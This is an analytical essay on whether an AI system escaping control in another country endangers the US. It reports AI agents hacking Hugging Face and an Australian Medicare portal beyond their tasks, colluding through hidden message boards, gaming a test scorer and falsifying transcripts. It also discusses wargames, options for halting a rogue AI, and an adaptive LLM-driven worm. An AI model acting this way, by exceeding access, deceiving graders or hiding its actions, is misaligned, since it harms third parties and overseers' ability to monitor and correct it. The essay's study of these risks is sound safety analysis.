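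To cause this kind of damage, the system would need access to industrial equipment or financial accounts, and financial accounts are becoming easier to access. AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, developers increasingly published tools that let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. AISI's count doesn't measure how much money the tools can move, and agents that move small sums of cryptocurrency don't threaten the American economy.

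American network security cannot stop this kind of damage because the damaged networks are abroad, which gives some support to the dependence claim. But American companies can hold larger inventories and find second suppliers, and the Federal Reserve can lend to banks in a panic. These measures reduce the harm, and they work equally well when the disruption has another cause, such as an earthquake.

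### Mistaking an accident for an attack

The US government might also respond to a runaway system as though a foreign government had sent it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that simulated a crisis of this kind four times, with different players each time. The 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts, acted as the president's senior national security advisers.

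In the first round, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their own and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw that they could hardly do both, because a government is unlikely to share information about its networks with a country mobilizing against it. Players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they were unsure whether further attacks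 were coming.

Smith and colleagues invented the attack, so the exercises are not evidence that AI agents could carry one out. They are better evidence of how officials might think when they don't know the cause of an attack, though players in a two-hour game face none of the real consequences. The worry is still reasonable, because an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory might attack from Chinese computers with Chinese software, as a Chinese military operation might. If the Chinese government said it was an accident, American officials would have to consider that it would say the same if it were guilty.

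Misattribution could therefore turn a fairly small accident into a war. The system would need only enough skill to do something alarming, which is far less than it would need to defeat a whole country's defences.

Good, quick evidence of who was responsible would be the best protection. The players wanted the government to invest in analysing AI-enabled attacks, and they noted that most people who understand AI work for private companies. They also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could help if each government believed what the other told it.

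Even a small ongoing war could make it harder to work out who was responsible, although Kempkey and colleagues add that AI might also make monitoring easier.

If an American AI agent launched an attack on Chinese networks that no American had ordered, Beijing might also mistake it for a deliberate one and retaliate against the United States.

### Stopping a system on foreign soil

Washington would first ask the country where the system was running to turn it off. If that country refused or couldn't, the United States would have poor options. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who worked on the RAND exercises, studied three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. He assumed an extreme emergency in which a system had spread or was about to spread around the world and threatened humanity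 and the survival of the American government.

One option for stopping such a system is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. Even then, buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and large data centres might be especially well protected. The pulse could do more harm to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond accordingly.

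Shutting down the internet would be less violent but extremely difficult, because it was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. The United States would need control of most of the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and many of those companies are foreign. It has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored copies of the address records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and delete its copies without the internet to help them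 coordinate.

Vermeer also considered using other AI programs against a rogue system. One kind would spread between computers and use up the processing power the system needed, and another would find and delete its copies. Nobody has shown that either would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of these programs too. He concluded that no existing tool was likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one.

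He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. He thought these would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if officials knew where the system was running. They are also much more plausible for the trillion-parameter model, which could run in relatively few places. But using them abroad requires either the host government's consent or an attack on its territory.

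Governments could also act before a system escapes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses a world in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to keep them from getting too far. Barnett and Scher see some value in slower development, but they rate the risk of war as high and doubt that the arrangement would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as a likely result of current AI development, and they would prefer an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI development and halt it everywhere. Monitoring chips for this purpose could also help officials find a large system after it escaped. But the proposal depends on cooperation between countries, which would be missing in the hardest cases.

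Giving other countries better safety techniques would require much less of them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that a state might share methods that reliably stop AI systems from replicating without human approval, provided the methods revealed no sensitive information. They note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because preventing them benefited both countries. No comparably reliable device exists for AI, so for now this is mainly a reason to research one.

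### Which routes depend on the country of origin

The country of origin matters most when Americans need its government to act or need to believe what it tells them. If an agent is attacking from its own laboratory's servers, American officials can order an American company to shut it down, and they could probably get a quick response from the British government if the laboratory were in Britain. With a Chinese laboratory, they would depend on the Chinese government to notice the problem, admit it and fix it. Origin matters even more when an AI's attack could be mistaken for a government's. An intrusion from a Canadian laboratory would embarrass Canada, but the same intrusion from a Chinese laboratory might lead to a military confrontation. In these two cases, the claim that an escape is equally dangerous wherever it happens looks false.

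The harm that reaches Americans through trade and finance depends on where the damage happens, not on where the system was built. A Dutch system that closed Chinese factories would hurt American buyers about as much as a Chinese system that did the same.

Where a system was built matters much less if it copies itself onto other people's computers, tampers with software or helps someone make a biological weapon. American police would face much the same problem with a copy on a server in Virginia whether its makers were in California or Hangzhou, although they would find the other copies sooner if the makers warned them and explained how the system worked. A back door in a shared program affects everyone who installs it, in any country. Infected air travelers could bring a virus made with an escaped system's help to the United States from almost anywhere.

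## Have AI systems already acted across borders without authorization?

AI systems have acted in a foreign country without authorization at least once. In June 2026 an agent that the American company OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government computer system, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. In both cases the agents attacked distant computers over the internet while OpenAI was still running them, which is the simplest of the routes to harm. OpenAI could switch its agents off once it knew what they were doing, but it learned late, and its first attempt to correct them failed.

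### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it ran the test with its safeguards against hacking switched off, to see everything the models could do, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with its safeguards on, did the rest.

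The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

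Hugging Face later published its own timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to Schneier, the company recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or about 160 an hour. The timeline starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on a stranger's rented computer, which they used as a base. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests.

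Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out serious alerts, flagged the intrusion, and its staff removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had told law enforcement and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know whose model was responsible. It guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both guesses assumed a person was directing the AI, which would have made the attack misuse.

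OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its systems led its staff to investigate, and the next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

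So for at least four days, the victim knew that an AI had attacked it but didn't know who had built the AI or that the attack was an accident. The players in RAND's exercise had to advise a president with much the same information.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

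The 700 were more than half of the agents that used the message board, but at most 3.5 percent of all the agents in the test, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. This suggests that the behaviour was a response to particular conditions more than a general tendency of the models, though any large laboratory can create those conditions by accident.

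METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them as well. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The technology newsletter Platformer had repeated that explanation and corrected it after METR published its findings.

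METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised, in their written reasoning, that it was outside their tasks. Some risked their own results to gather information for the group. Others tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

These findings have some weaknesses. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's text, though METR said the report notes every important removal. METR took no fee, but it admitted worrying that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. If that worry affected its account, it probably made the account milder.

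### The Australian Medicare portal

The earlier breach was smaller, but it's better evidence for a danger that crosses borders. On 18 June OpenAI was running an experimental model on the kind of research questions its customers might ask. One question, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

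The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then turned to a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site kept refusing the agent, which "didn’t accept no for an answer". Once inside, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. The site held only totals, so the agent could not have found anyone's medical history there. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access.

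Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August, and only because the attack on Hugging Face had led the company to review billions of earlier training and test runs. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, the Australian breach might still be unknown.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the breach by 12 August. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, and did so by emailing an inbox the agency keeps for tips from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the site had a flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

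OpenAI's first email also wrongly said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. A government that relied on the email would have underestimated what it had to repair.

OpenAI found that its models had also used three other Australian public bodies' systems in questionable ways. One model obtained job logs and configuration files from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, though it's unclear whether the state meant the information to be private. Agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the files they downloaded seem to have been public already. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access and for its own response.

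### Other cases, and how long they stayed hidden

Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, identified three further episodes from May and June, including the approach to the Institute of Health and Welfare. The other two targets were American, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a public statistics website. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) explains that agents began testing these sites for weaknesses when they couldn't get information by normal means. Transluce saw no evidence that they got in. It linked the Data USA activity to OpenAI but could not directly link the New Mexico activity to the company.

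OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links these summer incidents to the company's September decision to pause training of its latest models.

| Target | Target's country | Origin of the system | What the agents did | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | United States | OpenAI, United States | Broke in, 11–13 July | OpenAI told the victim after 9 days and the public after 10; the victim had already noticed |
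| Medicare statistics portal | Australia | OpenAI, United States | Broke in, 18 June | 84 days until OpenAI emailed the agency, 98 until the public knew |
| Three other public bodies | Australia | OpenAI, United States | Ranged from retrieving internal files to failed attempts, June | About three months |
| Data USA | United States | OpenAI, United States | Probed for weaknesses, May–June | Outside researchers identified the activity |
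| University of New Mexico library | United States | Not established | Probed for weaknesses, May–June | Outside researchers identified the activity |
| Government websites | United States | OpenAI, United States | Probed, summer | Public by 25 September |

OpenAI has disclosed the most cases, but other laboratories have had them too. On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. This is a small example of the route through shared software. Jose and Thomas report that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

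More cases may come to light. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information.

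### Which way the harm travelled

In every one of these cases where investigators have identified the system's maker, it was an American company. The clearest break-in abroad was from the United States into Australia, and the most damaging one hit Hugging Face, which The Straits Times describes as an American firm. None of the cases involved a Chinese laboratory's system reaching an American target, the scenario that worries many people in Washington.

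Schneier asked his readers to imagine the Hugging Face attack with a Chinese company's model behind it. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He is probably right, even though Hugging Face would have had the same facts in the first few days. The situation stayed calm in July because OpenAI could say within a week that the agents were its own, and people believed it.

The lack of a known Chinese case is weak evidence that Chinese systems have behaved better. The known cases became public because a victim noticed, outside researchers went looking, or a developer searched its old records and disclosed what it found. A foreign laboratory might be less likely to search its records and disclose the results. A victim may also never learn who made the system that tested its defences, as with the unidentified agents in New Mexico.

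If an AI agent in an American company's test can reach Canberra, an equally capable agent in a Hangzhou test could reach an American agency, provided its developers were as careless. But this is an inference from a similar case. The Australian breach involved an American developer and an Australian victim, so it does not prove that a loss of control abroad can reach the United States.

The cases also bear on the dependence claim. The harm to Hugging Face came from a laboratory that American law can regulate, so an American rule requiring better isolation of hacking tests, or quicker responses to alerts, might have prevented it. Domestic safety measures still had much to achieve in 2026, though these cases can't be used to estimate the risk from other countries.

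Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model to investigate the attack by American models. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real hacking commands. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

### Could OpenAI stop its agents?

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting internet access that they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed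 to act on. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI made its first real attempt to correct the problem on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July new agents had set up another message board and were reaching the internet again. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier, improper access was available, which may be why they looked for that access.

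On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the same service. The earlier agents did not need to be running for this to work. Deleting a model or ending its run doesn't undo the changes it has made, and a developer that overlooks those changes may leave a way in for the next system.

OpenAI's second attempt went much further. On 20 July the company blocked the test entirely, terminated what the agents had created, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had made. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down everything that used that family of research models, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model at issue. Four days later it found one more version still running and shut it down. Staff had missed it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had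 hidden itself.

OpenAI's first attempt to correct its agents' behaviour failed, but the agents stopped when it tried to shut them down. METR's evidence fits this, since the attack faded on 12 and 13 July partly because many agents' runs ended, for reasons METR couldn't establish. An agent that had copied itself to other computers, as the models in Air and colleagues' replication experiment did on instruction, would not have stopped when its run at OpenAI ended. The July agents had set up a base on someone else's machine, but OpenAI was still running the models that controlled it.

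No laboratory in these cases tried to switch a system off and failed. Such a failure would be the most important evidence for the shared-vulnerability argument, because it would show that a system had become a problem for everyone, not just its maker. The cases do show that agents can get into strangers' computers in another country against their makers' wishes, and that the makers may not find out for weeks.

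### Do these cases count as loss of control?

Nobody seriously disputes that the agents acted against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI said in a summary of its findings that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". People disagree about whether OpenAI was unable to correct or stop the agents.

Sceptics can reasonably argue that the whole affair was careless engineering, with consequences that ordinary security work could have prevented. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards and tested its models on breaking into software, so it is hardly surprising that they broke into software. Its staff saw alarms and decided to carry on, which was a failure of judgement rather than an inability to act. OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to pass the test,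 not to gain power or survive. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the breaches there were accidental and "not super sophisticated".

Some of this comes from OpenAI, which would much rather admit to a careless test than to an uncontrollable model. But the sceptical reading doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. METR, which had seen the transcripts, also found that agents cheated on a badly made test, and that those given impossible tasks were the most likely to start cheating.

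The explanation fits the Australian case much less well. The Medicare agent's task was to look up government spending on skin medicines, not to take a hacking test. It broke into a government server when the published figures proved hard to get. If an ordinary research question can lead to a break-in, a laboratory can't avoid the problem just by being careful with its hacking tests. Kwon's remark that the breaches were unsophisticated is not very reassuring, because the Australian government still failed to detect this one.

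Being able to end a run helps only if the developer notices a problem before the run is over, and OpenAI may have taken as long as 55 days to notice the Medicare breach. The agents also falsified transcripts, which people would rely on to notice a problem. In July the falsifications were few and small, and the agents aimed them at an automatic scorer, not at OpenAI's staff. A more capable system could use the same method to deceive the people monitoring it.

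Carelessness does not rule out loss of control. If a laboratory ever loses control of a dangerous system, the cause is quite likely to be ignored alarms and a test restarted too soon. The first premise of the shared-vulnerability argument requires only one developer to make that kind of mistake, and OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced laboratories, made several in two months.

Whether these incidents count as a loss of control depends on the definition. The July attack arguably meets the European Union's definition, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents between 5 and 20 July. It falls well short of the stricter standard in Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI did regain control. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, both breaches look like deviation, the mildest degree, since the harm was limited and the people responsible could contain it once they tried. That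 seems the fairest description. The incidents are therefore useful evidence about what agents will do and how slowly companies notice, but poor evidence about whether a determined developer could stop a much stronger system.

The dispute also affects who should respond. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the Medicare breach "a significant escalation in seriousness". But he told Jose and Thomas that before writing new laws for AI, policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorized intrusion. Schneier similarly asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But that law mostly punishes people who gain access intentionally, and OpenAI didn't intend any of this. Schneier answered with the precedent of the Morris worm, a student's program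 that spread through the early internet in 1988. It was also an experiment that got out of the lab, and its author was convicted.

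## Is an escaped AI like a computer worm?

A computer worm copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help, while a virus in the strict sense spreads only when somebody passes it on, usually unknowingly. The Morris worm, which Schneier cited as a precedent for the OpenAI case, was the first program to spread across a network entirely by itself. It comes closest to a loss of control, because its author tried to stop it and couldn't. WannaCry and NotPetya did far more damage in 2017. Their makers released them on purpose, which is misuse rather than a loss of control, but NotPetya spread well beyond the country its makers were attacking.

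### The Morris worm and WannaCry

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers and mainly served researchers. Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), reconstructed what followed. The first reports came in at 9 p.m. on 2 November, and by early the next morning the worm was on thousands of machines. It exploited two flaws in common software, guessed weak passwords, and spread easily between computers that let each other's users in without a password. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that the infected machines slowed down badly.

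Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 seems to come from an estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the worm had reached 10 percent of the machines there, a rate that somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. With few measurements available, he estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

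Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. University programmers worked out how the worm spread and published patches by late on 3 November. Most sites had removed the worm by the following evening. Many had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which made it harder to get the patches.

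WannaCry began on 12 May 2017. Within days it encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It also disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, attributes the attack to North Korea. He estimates that WannaCry, NotPetya and Yaha, an earlier attack from India, together cost about $40 billion after adjusting for inflation, with Yaha accounting for half. NotPetya cost about $10 billion before that adjustment, which leaves somewhat less than $10 billion for WannaCry.

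Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the outbreak on its first day. He saw that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it. The address turned out to be a kill switch, because copies of the worm that got an answer from it shut themselves down. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but many organisations had not installed it.

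### How NotPetya reached American and Russian companies

NotPetya struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017. According to Bad.Technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage*, the attackers hid it in an update to MeDoc, an accounting program widely used there. Companies that used MeDoc installed the update themselves, much as American firms might install software that an AI had tampered with. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

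Once inside a company, NotPetya copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network. It exploited the flaw that WannaCry had used, which the Council on Foreign Relations (2018) traced to a leak of hacking tools from the U.S. National Security Agency. It also collected administrators' passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. The stolen passwords worked even on computers with Microsoft's patch for the flaw, so a company that had installed the patch everywhere could still lose most of its machines.

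NotPetya could infect a foreign company through a single office in Ukraine if that office's network connected to the rest of the company without internal barriers. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to close ports around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers. The malware reached more than 60 countries besides Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that it infected about 200,000 computers, but such estimates are rough.

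American victims included the food company Mondelez and the drug manufacturer Merck. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020) charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. According to the indictment, a delivery company owned by FedEx, a large American drug manufacturer, and a Pennsylvania health system with about 80 affected medical facilities lost nearly $1 billion between them.

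Johansmeyer's estimates are higher, at $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data, and $1 billion for FedEx. He puts Ukraine's losses at no more than $560 million. By either count, an attack on Ukraine cost a few American-owned companies more than it cost Ukraine, though Ukraine lost far more than the United States relative to the size of its economy.

The usual $10 billion estimate of the worldwide damage is not well supported. Johansmeyer could trace only $4.9 billion to particular victims, and he assumed that companies that published no figures had lost little. If he is right, the true total may be closer to $5 billion.

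These totals may also leave out some of the harm to companies that NotPetya never infected. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found that the disruption spread from the firms it hit directly to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits four-fold. A company could therefore install every patch and still lose money because its shipper hadn't. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

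Russian companies suffered too, including the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. A post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, described the wider spread as inadvertent. American prosecutors alleged something closer to recklessness, saying the officers acted for Russia's benefit "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties".

Nobody found a kill switch that worked on every copy of NotPetya. The main outbreak lasted about two days and seems to have ended largely because of how the attackers designed it. NotPetya scanned for new computers to infect mostly on networks it had already entered, rather than across the internet, and it made infected computers unusable, so they could no longer spread it. Companies disconnected the computers that still worked and rebuilt the others.

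### Does distance protect anyone?

Distance did not weaken any of these worms. NotPetya could spread from Kyiv to Pennsylvania as easily as from Kyiv to Warsaw if a company's network connected the two places. Distance would not hinder an agent that attacks over the internet either, as the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal showed.

But infections still varied widely between countries. The cybersecurity company ESET found that about three quarters of NotPetya infections were in Ukraine, because companies there used the tampered accounting program. If the attackers had tampered with an American payroll program instead, most of the infected computers would probably have been American. Where a worm's makers came from mattered less than where they released it and what software it spread through.

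An AI that escaped in Hangzhou might likewise spread first through Chinese cloud companies and software. American defenders would then have a little time to prepare if they learned of the escape. They couldn't count on having that time, because an agent can go straight for a distant target, whereas NotPetya had to follow the connections it found.

### How badly did the worm hurt Russia?

A government has more reason to prevent escapes if they usually harm its own country. NotPetya harmed Russia, but apparently not much. Johansmeyer estimates Russia's losses at $245 million, or about 2.5 percent of the $10 billion total.

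That estimate rests on several guesses. He took the losses of Maersk and Merck as a share of their revenue, applied the same share to Rosneft and Sberbank, and then kept only a fifth because the Russian companies had continued to operate. He admits that any such fraction "would seem arbitrary". He then scaled the figure up to cover Russia's other victims. Even tripled, his estimate would be only about 0.05 percent of Russia's annual output.

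Johansmeyer concludes that governments worry too much about their cyberweapons hurting their own economies. If Beijing reasoned the same way about escaped AI, fear of damage at home might not make it careful. But NotPetya was a fixed program that did most of its damage in two days, so Russia's light losses from it are poor evidence of what a country might suffer from an AI that kept finding new ways into its computers.

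### The least protected computers

Worms spread most easily among poorly maintained computers. GAO found that many of the people who managed research computers in 1988 did so part-time and weren't very concerned about security. More than a month after the Morris worm's outbreak, some software companies still had no patches for the main flaws it had used. In 2017 patches were available before WannaCry and NotPetya struck, but organisations that hadn't installed them were still vulnerable.

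One careless organisation could also endanger others. A worm that infected one computer inside a company could reach machines that outsiders could not, and the Morris worm spread quickly between computers whose managers had chosen to trust one another. An escaped agent could similarly use a badly protected computer in one country to attack targets in another.

This gives Americans a reason to care about computer security abroad, but relying on foreign computer security differs from relying on the safety of foreign AI laboratories. A hospital in Ohio can limit what a careless supplier's computers can reach, but it has no comparable way to make a laboratory in another country more careful.

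### Worms that use language models

Older worms broke into computers using methods their makers had chosen in advance. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out a separate method for each computer. It is directed by an open-weight model that was published in 2025 and runs on a single accelerator chip. Guan and colleagues withheld many details to keep criminals from copying their work.

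Researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They released it 15 times and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrator access to about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20.

A single attempt to break into a machine succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Attempts usually failed because the model made mistakes in its code. Other copies then tried again, and three attempts would succeed about 82 percent of the time if each had the same independent chance ($1 - 0.56^3 \approx 0.82$). But some machines were much harder to break into than others, so the worm slowed as the easy ones ran out.

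The worm also exploited newly published flaws. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and gave the worm access to public information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Organisations can take months to install a patch, as they did before WannaCry, so a worm that reads about a new flaw and exploits it within days could reach them well before they install the patch.

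Guan and colleagues made the test easy for the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, none had software to detect intruders, and any machine could connect to any other. In the main trials, the model ran on a shared pool of chips, so the worm didn't need to install it on new machines. The team tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The results are good evidence that a worm can adapt, but weak evidence about how far it would spread in a company with decent defences.

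The worm was also slow, because the model has to reason about each target, which takes hundreds of steps. It took about five days to reach half of a network of 33 machines, whereas the Morris worm reached thousands of computers overnight. Defenders would currently have more time to respond than they had in 2017, although faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time.

The replication experiment by Air and colleagues also suggests that a model can adapt as it spreads. In the chain from Canada to India, the model exploited a different kind of weakness on each of the three computers it broke into. The copies varied in how they transferred the model's files and set them up, which would make it harder for security software to recognise them by a fixed pattern.

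In both experiments, people told the system to spread. An AI that escaped on its own initiative would first have to get hold of its own weights.

### Patches, kill switches and scarce chips

Anyone with the right skills could help stop the older worms. Programmers in Berkeley published patches for the Morris worm, and a researcher in Britain disabled WannaCry without help from the government that launched it. Every company could also protect its own machines. This differs greatly from cases in which only the country of origin can turn a system off.

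An adaptive worm makes patching less effective because it can look for another weakness after somebody fixes the one it was using. Earlier worms also had methods that no software patch prevents. The Morris worm could guess passwords and NotPetya could steal them, so Guan and colleagues overstate the contrast a little when they write that until now patches have been enough to halt worms. An AI-driven worm makes this old problem much worse because it can try many more kinds of weakness than its makers could have prepared for.

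An escaped AI is unlikely to have a kill switch like WannaCry's, which existed only because its programmers had written it into the worm. Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point of failure. If defenders clean some computers, the copies on others keep running and can break back in.

The AI-driven worm's need for hardware is a serious weakness. Worms such as WannaCry could run on ordinary office computers. The AI-driven worm could attack those computers and install part of itself on them, but it needed a machine with a suitable chip to do the reasoning, and only 5 of the 33 machines in the simulated company were meant to have one. If defenders shut down every chip the worm was using, the copies elsewhere could no longer plan. Most companies probably know which of their computers have such chips, but finding all of them across several countries would be much harder, unless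 the model was so large that only specialised data centres could run it.

The fifth question, whether the country of origin would hide what happened, mattered little with the older worms. Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya, and the British and American governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly. Engineers could study how the worm worked in the meantime, because a worm leaves a copy of its code on the victim's computer.

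Silence about an escape would do more harm with an AI than with a computer worm. An agent that attacked from its own laboratory's servers would leave only traces of its actions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Even if defenders captured a full copy of the model, they couldn't reliably read its plans from its weights. The laboratory that trained it would know much more about its abilities and habits, so Americans would depend more on the laboratory's willingness to share that knowledge.

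### A worm has no aims

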